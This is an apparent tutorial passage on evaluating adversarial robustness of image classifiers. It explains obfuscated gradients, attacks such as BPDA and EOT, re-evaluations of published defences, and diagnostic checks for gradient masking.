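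Starting PGD from a random point helps only a little. The harmful values, from 0.44 to 0.45, make up one twenty-fourth of the allowed range from 0.44 to 0.68, and a random start is much less likely to land on a harmful input when the input is a picture with thousands of values. The rounding also hasn't made the classifier safer overall. It moved the boundary from 0.5 to 0.45, so positive inputs are now 0.05 farther from it and negative inputs 0.05 closer.

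Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in this example. Stochastic gradients change at random each time the attacker computes them. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use as they pass back through a very long computation. For each type, they developed a way to recover a usable gradient, and they tested these methods on defences that other researchers had just published.

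### Shattered gradients

A gradient shatters when the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or when numerical errors corrupt the gradient. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass, which computes the model's output, needs no derivatives, so the attacker leaves it unchanged. The backward pass multiplies derivatives from the loss back to the input, and there the attacker uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles the operation.

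Many defences put a preprocessor g in front of a classifier f and design g to change the picture very little, so that g(x) ≈ x. The simplest smooth substitute is then the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker preprocesses the current picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses it as if it were the gradient at the unprocessed picture. If the troublesome operation is another layer of the network, the attacker looks for a differentiable function that approximates that layer.

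In the opening example, the loss for the label "positive" falls as the number reaching the classifier rises. The substitute gradient is therefore negative, so PGD lowers x. With a step size of 0.03, the attack goes as follows.

| Step | x | Rounded value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.6 | positive |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.5 | positive |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | positive |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.5 | positive |
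| 4 | 0.44 | 0.4 | negative |

Step 3 shows why the forward pass has to stay exact. An attacker who removed the rounding would stop at 0.47, because the bare classifier classifies that as "negative". The defended system rounds 0.47 to 0.5 and classifies it correctly, so the attack would fail. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes against real defences, the attack became many times weaker in one case and useless in another. BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD because its gradients are only approximate.

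Thermometer encoding is a defence that shatters gradients. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, wanted to make networks less linear, since small changes to many pixels add up in a linear model. Their encoding replaces each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x>k/l\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel value x don't change any of the ten digits, so the gradient with respect to x is zero and ordinary PGD can't update the input. Buckman and colleagues therefore built their own attack for these discrete codes, and used it both to train the network adversarially and to test it. They reported that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack had risen from 50.00% to 79.16%.

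To attack the encoding with BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

Rounding every positive entry up to 1 restores the original encoding. (The paper prints "floor" here, probably by mistake, since that would turn nearly every entry into 0.) The ramp has slope 1 for each level below x and slope 0 for the rest. For a pixel of 0.66, the attacker adds up the gradient entries for the first six digits and uses the total as the pixel's gradient.

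They first reproduced the 80% accuracy using the inventors' attack at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced the same network's accuracy to 30%. A network that used the encoding without adversarial training was 50% accurate under the inventors' attack and 0% accurate under BPDA. Even at about half that ε, its accuracy was only 1%, which was no measurable improvement over an ordinary network.

### Stochastic gradients

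Some defences change the picture or the network at random each time they classify something. An attacker who computes a gradient gets the right answer for one random draw, but the defence will make a different draw when it classifies the finished picture. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles this by attacking the average over all draws. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, then

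$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing k transformations at each step and averaging their gradients. Suppose one entry of the gradient averages 1 over the draws, with a standard deviation of 3 and roughly normal noise. A single draw then has the wrong sign about 37% of the time, the average of ten draws about 15%, and the average of a hundred less than 0.1%.

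*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simple defence of this kind for ImageNet. It enlarges a picture of 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 × 331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Inception-v3, one of the networks tested, classified every picture in a chosen set correctly without the defence and 97.3% of them correctly with it.

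They did consider attackers who knew about the randomness. Their strongest test used 21 fixed patterns, made from five picture sizes and five positions, and looked for alterations that fooled the network under all of them. They wrote that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. The lowest accuracy they found for Inception-v3 was 32.8%. They measured this figure on 500 pictures the network had originally classified correctly, so it isn't adversarial accuracy over a whole test set.

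Their results suggest what went wrong. An iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns, but accuracy on the same pictures was 62.9% when the defence drew new patterns. The attack's alterations worked for those 21 patterns and few others. The one-step attack was less specific, with accuracy of 30.4% on the fixed patterns and 32.8% on new ones, so the simplest method produced the lowest accuracy on new patterns.

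EOT draws a few new patterns at each step instead of using all 12,528, which stops the alteration from fitting any particular set. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, and in every case the network gave the wrong label they had chosen in advance. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong ten times out of ten. Their budget was 0.031, whereas the 32.8% was measured with a larger budget of 10/255, or about 0.039.

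Xie and colleagues report that the defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a competition that tested them against 156 attacks. The 0.0% applies to Inception-v3 without adversarial training. It shows that the randomness, which was the new part of the defence, gave no protection on its own, but it doesn't show how the combined entry would have done against EOT.

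### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence may run a long loop of computation before it classifies an image. Computing gradients through this loop is like computing them through an extremely deep network, because the backward pass multiplies derivatives across every step.

PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, has such a loop. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) found that adversarial examples tend to be improbable pictures according to a PixelCNN, a model that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the values before it. The defence "purifies" a picture by going through its values in order and replacing each with the most probable value within a set distance of the original, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Each choice depends on earlier ones, and a CIFAR-10 picture needs 3,072 choices.

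If every step reduced the gradient by 10%, 3,072 steps would leave about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ of it. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds such a number to zero. If every step enlarged the gradient by 10%, it would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁷ and exceed the largest number this arithmetic can hold. Real loops don't shrink or enlarge gradients so evenly, but long ones can easily produce either result.

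Song and colleagues called their attacks white-box because the attacker had the classifier's weights. However, the attacks ignored the purifier, so they weren't white-box in the sense of full access to the defence. The headline result was a rise from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack they tried. For an ordinarily trained classifier at ε = 0.031, the claimed accuracy was 46%, according to Athalye and colleagues, who chose this version to attack. They used BPDA with the identity function, which fits well because a purifier is supposed to change the picture only slightly. Accuracy fell to 9%. (They rebuilt the defence with PixelCNN++, a close relative of the original model, because a trained copy was available.)

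BPDA works here because it skips the loop on the backward pass. There is another way round a loop, called reparameterisation, which avoids computing the loop's gradient by searching only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker needs a differentiable function h such that

$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for all }z$$

and then builds the adversarial example as x = h(z). Since the defence g doesn't alter this x, the defended output f(g(x)) is just f(h(z)). The attacker can search over z with gradients that pass through h once and never enter the loop.

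Athalye and colleagues applied the idea to Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST digits. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture of a digit. To classify x, the defence searches by gradient descent for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead. The generator itself can serve as h, because a perfect search would return any picture that G had made. The attacker minimises

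$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong and c sets how much that matters compared with staying close to x. After 50,000 steps per digit, which took less than a minute, this found an adversarial example every time. The average distance was less than one and a half times what it took to fool the undefended classifier.

But these examples didn't fool the Defense-GAN implementation. Although G could already generate them, the defence's imperfect search moved them to other images. A separate attack with BPDA reduced accuracy to 55%. So the principle behind the defence fails completely, but the implementation still resists about half the time because of errors in its search. The 55% is weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

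### The nine ICLR defences

These attacks come from a case study of defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues studied the nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, which excluded two defences with certificates and one that claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine had been offered by its inventors as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a defence.

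They tested each defence under its own threat model, with the dataset, distance and budget from the original paper. A larger budget would have made the defence easier to break, but it wouldn't have refuted the original claim. The attacker knew the classifier, the defence and the distribution of any randomness, but not the particular random values drawn. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 images and tried to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

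| Defence | Data | Type of obfuscation | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | Not offered as a defence | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
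| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | One-step attack only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | Over 95% (strongest version) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 16% | 15% |

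The CIFAR-10 rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, except cascade adversarial training, which uses 0.015. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN partly. These counts are for each defence alone, so the six include thermometer encoding, which keeps 30% accuracy when combined with adversarial training.

Several of these defences took more than one technique to attack. The input transformations included JPEG compression and a method that rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures. The patch method is random and has no useful derivative, so the attack combined BPDA with EOT. Stochastic activation pruning switches off parts of the network at random, and its original test used only a single gradient step from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues got a useful gradient by averaging ten draws, but they also had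 to fix a numerical fault caused by the defence dividing by numbers close to zero.

A defence can have a gradient that is useless to an attacker. Local intrinsic dimensionality, for example, is used to detect adversarial examples. It measures how far a picture is from its nearest neighbours, as the network represents them, and adversarial examples tend to have unusual values. Its inventors attacked the detector with gradients and had no success. The distance to the current neighbours has a derivative, but as the picture moves, other pictures become its nearest neighbours and the old direction no longer helps. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector instead of trying to repair this gradient, and built adversarial examples that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

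#### Why adversarial training kept 47%

Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack on each training picture. After training, the defence consists only of the new parameters. It adds no rounding, random draw or loop between the picture and the loss, so an attacker can compute the gradient in the usual way.

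PGD also succeeds on roughly half the pictures, which is some evidence that the gradient carries useful information. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy, and they note that Mądry and colleagues had already checked for the usual signs of masking. Athalye and colleagues say only that they "believe" adversarial training doesn't obfuscate gradients, which seems suitably cautious. They also say that training against ℓ∞ alterations gives only limited protection against alterations measured by other distances.

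The robustness claim for cascade adversarial training, a variant that reuses adversarial examples from an earlier network, held up because the original paper had already reported only 16% accuracy under a strong attack. The defence is much weaker than ordinary adversarial training, which keeps over 70% at the same perturbation budget.

#### The loss behind the thermometer figure

In the published results, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy from 50% to about 80%. Under the new attack, adversarial accuracy is 30% with the encoding and 47% with adversarial training alone, so anyone who added the encoding because of the paper would have lost about 17 points instead of gaining the expected 30 or so.

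The defence lowered accuracy, rather than leaving it unchanged, because the weak attack was also used in training. Adversarial training can correct only the mistakes that its attack finds. The inventors' attack missed most of the harmful alterations that BPDA later found, so the network had little training on them.

Both figures are upper bounds, so a better attack could still change the comparison. But adversarial training would have to lose another 17 points, with no further loss for the combination, for the two to be equal. The result for PixelDefend was similar but milder. Athalye and colleagues found that adding it to an adversarially trained classifier brought no extra robustness, despite thousands of purification steps per picture.

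### Masking that training produces by accident

All seven obfuscating defences mask gradients through an identifiable component, such as a rounding step or a loop. The designers didn't always intend this. Thermometer encoding, for example, was meant to make the network less linear. Some designers did treat the difficulty of computing gradients as part of the protection. In either case, the masking follows from the design, so any copy of the defence will have it.

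Training can also cause gradient masking. Even when every operation in the network has an ordinary derivative, training can produce parameters that make those derivatives misleading. Athalye and colleagues mention earlier networks that had learned to make their gradients point in the wrong direction. Inspecting the code won't reveal this kind of masking, and two training runs of the same program can differ in whether they produce it.

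*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports this in TRADES, a training method by Zhang and colleagues that is one of the most common starting points for new defences. The paper tests small networks (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. The two networks below differed only in their random seed. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, searches at random and uses no gradients.

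| | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

An evaluator who reported clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would prefer the unstable network to the regular one on both measures. Under AutoAttack, however, the unstable network's accuracy is about half that of the regular one. Reporting both clean and adversarial accuracy does not prevent a false robustness claim if the attack used to measure adversarial accuracy has failed.

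The usual way of choosing which version of a network to keep makes this worse. Li and colleagues tested each network with PGD after every pass through the training data and kept the version with the highest score. If masking inflates that score for a while, the version kept will tend to come from that period.

Their explanation starts from the quantity that TRADES minimises:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

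The first term rewards the correct answer on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities for the altered picture differ from those for the clean one, and β sets how much this difference counts. During training, an attack searches for the alteration that produces the largest difference, and the parameters then change to reduce it. The difference the attack finds can shrink because the network's answers have become stable, or because the loss has become so uneven around each picture that the attack misses alterations that still produce a large difference.

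Several observations fit the second possibility. When masking began in one of Li and colleagues' runs, accuracy on attacked training pictures suddenly rose to match accuracy on clean ones, and at times exceeded it. The attack had clearly stopped working, since it sometimes made pictures easier to classify. At the same point, the gradient of the KL term jumped repeatedly while that of the first term stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues also note that TRADES resembles logit pairing, an older method that pushes the network's raw scores for clean and altered pictures together, which researchers abandoned after finding that it masked gradients. These observations make the explanation plausible, though much of the close analysis follows a single random seed.

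How often it happens depends heavily on the settings. The table shows how many CIFAR-100 runs out of ten had accuracy at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. Batch size is the number of images per training update. The learning rate was 0.1 throughout.

| | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| β = 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| β = 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

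A lower learning rate also helped prevent masking. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, masking appeared in all ten runs at a learning rate of 0.05 and in none at 0.01.

These results don't discredit every published TRADES figure. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, only one run in 18 showed masking, and it had the lowest β. Most of the experiments kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it in stages during training, none of the three runs with β = 3 or the three with β = 6 showed masking, though three runs per setting can't rule out a problem that depends on the random seed. All three runs with β = 1 still showed masking, with average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. TRADES results that combine a low β, many classes and no attack beyond PGD are therefore the most suspect.

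In some runs the masking disappeared without any intervention. Clean training accuracy dipped slightly, the parameters changed sharply, and the loss became smooth again. Li and colleagues based a repair on this observation. After each pass through the data, they check how well PGD has converged, and if it has done so poorly, they add random noise to the images in the next ten batches. On the same seeds that had produced masking, the repair lowered average accuracy under PGD from 27.6% to 24.5% but raised it under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%. An evaluator who ran only PGD would therefore rate the repaired networks as less robust, even though they withstand AutoAttack more often.

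The attacker's choice of loss can cause another kind of masking. If the loss is the sum of several terms, the gradient of one term can outweigh the others, and the attack then follows a poor direction even though every derivative is correct. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, lists these "imbalanced gradients" as a separate problem from obfuscated ones. The defence may then contain nothing to work around, and the evaluator has to change the loss.

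## Checking whether an attack failed for the wrong reason

Suppose a defended model keeps 71% accuracy under PGD. The model may be that robust, or PGD may have missed most of the adversarial examples. An evaluator can check by running an attack that should do worse than PGD, such as one with fewer steps or less information. If this weaker attack does better, it has found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

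Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples when the gradient attack doesn't.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.

Carlini and colleagues add checks on whether the attack had finished searching. It is easiest to start with the checks that need only the attack already in use.

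### Checks on the attack itself

PGD can't move without a gradient, so the evaluator should first check that the gradient isn't zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read the marks on ballot papers and found that two ordinary networks had zero gradients after training. The networks were often so confident that limited numerical precision rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. A modified loss solved the problem.

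The next comparison is between PGD and the one-step attack. PGD can take the same step and then correct it, so it should lower the model's accuracy further. If it doesn't, it may have got stuck, or its steps may be too large. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single picture. The loss should mostly move in the attacker's favour, and if it doesn't, a smaller step may help.

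To find out whether PGD stopped too early, the evaluator doubles the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the first figure was too high, and the evaluator keeps doubling until accuracy levels off. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. Step size also matters. For example, seven steps of 1/255 can't get from the original picture to the edge of an 8/255 budget.

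Random restarts help when the gradient is misleading near one starting point but useful near another. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more starting points work well.

None of this helps much if the gradient is zero at every point where the attack computes it, as in the rounding example of the previous section. Convergence means only that more steps of the same attack won't help.

### Larger budgets and the grey picture

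Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. Measured accuracy can still rise, because PGD takes a different path at each budget and may do worse at the larger one. If it does rise, the attack at the larger budget has failed on at least one input where the attack at the smaller budget succeeded.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of a quantum attention model, ran PGD separately at several budgets. The loss rose steadily with the budget in 35 of 40 distinct cases, each involving a single test example. For its published curve, the paper carries successful alterations forward from smaller budgets to larger ones. This gives a tighter bound, but it also means the curve can never fall. A steadily rising curve is one of the paper's four conditions for a robustness claim, so that condition is always met. Only the separate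 runs, which the paper also reports, can reveal a problem.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, no defence can guarantee more than 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of the middle value, and an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey square. The model then receives the same input each time, and any single answer is right for only 10% of pictures. A randomised defence may vary its answers, but it still averages 10% because the grey square contains no information about the original. If PGD leaves more than 10% accuracy at this budget, it is weaker than this grey-square attack, which requires no search.

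At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with any other. Accuracy should then fall to zero, unless the model gives every picture the same label.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget and extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero. A curve that rises anywhere, or levels off above chance, shows that the attack is failing. High accuracy can be suspicious even at budgets well below 0.5. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 0.2 make most images unrecognisable, though people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3.

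*Keep It Real* (2025) used a large-budget test on defences that compress and rebuild each picture before classifying it. Every model failed under 400 steps of PGD except one, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to gradient masking. The paper also argues that a model's robustness at small budgets is more likely to be genuine if the model fails at large ones.

That inference is weak. In the rounding example, with an input of 0.56 and a budget of 0.5, a random starting point has a 41% chance of landing on a harmful value, and at least one of ten starts will almost certainly do so. At the original budget of 0.12, ten starts succeed only about 35% of the time. The gradient is useless at both budgets, so PGD with restarts depends on these random starts. It would pass the large-budget test and still miss most of the adversarial examples at the small budget.

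### Attacks that don't use the model's gradient

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack beats PGD, PGD is not using its white-box access effectively. Square Attack beat PGD on the unstable TRADES network in the previous section.

Some black-box attacks estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different pictures and comparing the model's confidence. Others, such as the Boundary Attack, need only the predicted label. These are slower, but a defence can't disrupt them by rounding its confidence values. Carlini and colleagues warn that black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries, so the failure of a short run is weak evidence of robustness. In 2019 they found that the best gradient-free attacks did badly against randomised models, so this check is less useful for those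 models.

For a transfer attack, they advise using a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model. The same network without its defence is a good first choice. The attacker should keep altering each picture until the substitute misclassifies it with high confidence, because such pictures are more likely to cause errors in the defended model too.

The best way to compare attacks is image by image. If PGD leaves 50% accuracy and a black-box attack leaves 55%, the averages look right, but the black-box attack may still have fooled the model on images where PGD failed. Those images are the best place to look for the cause of PGD's failure.

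Random sampling is the crudest check. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random alterations within the budget. If one succeeds where PGD failed, PGD needs improving, but finding none is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since harmful alterations may be too rare to hit by chance.

### A worked example

These readings are invented. The test set has ten equally common classes, and the first three rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

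| Attack | Accuracy | What the reading reveals |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 71% | Nothing on its own |
| One-step | 52% | PGD missed a harmful alteration on at least 19 pictures in every 100 |
| Transfer | 45% | PGD missed one on at least 26 in every 100 |
| PGD at a budget of 0.5 | 38% | At least 28 in every 100 survived PGD although a grey square would have fooled the model |

The evaluator can't use the 71%, because adversarial accuracy is at most 45%, and lower if the one-step and transfer attacks succeeded on different pictures. Even without the other attacks, the last row would show that PGD is failing, since no defence could have produced that result.

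The evaluator should next plot the loss along a few PGD runs and compute the gradient several times for the same image. If the loss never moves, the evaluator should look for a rounding step, which BPDA can handle, or a saturated output, which may need a different loss. If the repeated gradients differ, the defence is random, and the attack should average over its randomness. If the loss rises and falls from step to step, the steps may be too large. Since the substitute's gradients worked in the transfer attack, the likely cause is whatever the defended model has that the substitute lacks.

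After the repair, the evaluator reruns the whole evaluation. Suppose PGD now leaves 31% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 0% at 0.5. Accuracy now falls as the limit grows, as it should, but 31% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so the final figure may be slightly lower.

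### A defence that passed the five signs

Parametric noise injection adds fresh random noise inside a network, usually to the weights, each time it classifies a picture. Rakin, He and Fan (2018) combined it with adversarial training in *Parametric Noise Injection* and set the amount of noise in each layer through training. On CIFAR-10, a small network with the noise had 45.94% accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.14% for adversarial training alone.

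They knew that random noise might mask the gradient, so they checked for the five signs of masking. PGD beat the one-step attack, transfer attacks did poorly, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They didn't run the random sampling test, arguing that PGD already found adversarial examples at larger budgets. Accuracy also levelled off after 40 attack steps and stayed level up to 100. They reasoned that if the noise had been misleading the attack, more steps would eventually have broken the defence.

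Less reassuringly, when they switched the noise off at test time, accuracy under PGD dropped to 31.45%, below that of adversarial training alone. The noise may have been hindering the attack, or the network may have come to depend on the noise it was trained with.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested the first possibility by averaging the gradient over 25 noise draws at each step. They used a larger network, ResNet-50, on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255.

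| | Clean accuracy | One-step | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | No noise to average |
| With noise in the weights | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to add almost ten points of robustness. With averaged gradients, the noisy network is more than six points less robust than the one without noise. The noise did raise clean accuracy by about four points. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all 16 noisy networks they tested, including versions of a second architecture.

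The signs did not reveal this because they depend only on how the attacks rank. The noise made the accuracy measured under PGD 16 points too high, but PGD still did better than the one-step attack, as expected. A sign appears only when masking weakens an attack so much that a cruder one does better.

Popovic and colleagues did not repeat all five checks on their own networks. They relied on results from Rakin and colleagues, who had used different data and skipped one of the checks, so the counterexample combines two experiments. It still supports their conclusion that the five signs can expose masking but can't rule it out. Athalye and colleagues had said from the start that the signs might not cover every case, yet Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that treated passing the checks as sufficient. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients, but concede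 that even this may not catch every case of masking.

Some newer papers make a similar claim with different tests. *DRIFT* (2025) checks the size and accuracy of its defence's gradients "to rule out gradient obfuscation". The accuracy test nudges a picture slightly in a random direction and compares the change in loss with the change that the gradient predicts. The typical gradient had a length of 1.67, and the mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. But a gradient can be accurate close to the picture and still lead the attack to a point where it stops making progress. The mismatch also needs to be compared with the slope that the gradient predicts. The network tested, ViT-B/16, normally takes pictures with about 150,000 values, and a gradient of length 1.67 then predicts a slope of only about 0.004 in a typical random direction. If the reported mismatch is an absolute difference, it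 is about as large as the slope itself.

Talluri likewise finds no single procedure that handles masking in deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

### Following the attack's path

Comparing final accuracies can reveal that an attack failed, but the reason is often easier to find in the steps it took. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common failures into automatic tests, each with a suggested repair. The first two come before the attack, on a small random sample of pictures:

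1. **Unavailable gradients.** The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error. The repair is BPDA.
2. **Unstable predictions.** The loss changes by an average of 10% or more across 100 random points very close to the picture. The repair is to average gradients.
3. **Silent success.** The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later picture that the model classifies correctly. The repair is to keep the best picture found.
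4. **Incomplete optimisation.** The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The repair is more steps or a different step size.
5. **Transfer failure.** The altered picture fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real one. The attack needs to include the missing parts of the defence.
6. **Unconstrained attack failure.** The attack fails even with an unlimited budget. The repair is usually a different loss.

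Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. Because of it, an evaluator could measure a falsely high accuracy even for a model with no defence.

They applied the tests to seven defences, using 100 pictures for each.

| Defence | Original attack | Main problems found | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients | 1% |
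| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | Incomplete optimisation | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 1% |
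| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | Incomplete optimisation | 3% |

For ensemble diversity, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 was enough to lower accuracy from 48% to zero. The tests raised no warning for an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy, or for an undefended network with 0%. For k-Winners-Take-All, some warnings remained after the repair, so the 9% may still be too high. Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because other researchers had already found that their evaluations were wrong. The results therefore show that the tests can explain known failures, but are weaker evidence of how often they would catch new ones.

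They also tested six published robust models with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Unlimited attacks failed on at least two of ten pictures for every model, and on all ten for one. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for the five models where only some attacks failed. An attack that gets stuck far from the original picture may still search well within 8/255. The warning is therefore a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall. Pintor and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger attack may still succeed when no warning appears.

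In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether the shape of an attack's path shows how robust a model is. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD runs against three versions of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.2 |
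|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies differed by almost 60 points at a budget of 0.2, so Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness. However, the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differed by only about two points, so one would expect the curves to be similar.

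Gradient directions are more informative. Durgule measured how closely the directions of the gradients at consecutive steps agreed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. PGD did about equally well against both, so unsteady gradients alone don't show that an attack is failing.

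Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the models best. But the share of pictures that survive all 20 steps is a measure of accuracy under attack, so part of this result is true by definition. The study also didn't include a model with known masking or a gradient-free attack, so it can't show whether any of these measures would distinguish masking from real robustness.

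### Planting an adversarial example

After all these checks, the evaluator is still unsure whether there was an adversarial example left to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid this problem by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then running the same attack on the changed model.

To test an attack, the evaluator takes each test picture and keeps all of the network's layers except the last. The evaluator samples altered pictures well inside the budget and others exactly on its edge, then trains a new last layer to separate the two groups. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the edge pictures are adversarial examples for the original picture, because they are within the budget and the modified network labels them differently. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial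 example for at least 95% of the test pictures. The evaluator also gives random sampling about as many tries as the attack. If random sampling does nearly as well, the test was too easy to show whether the attack works.

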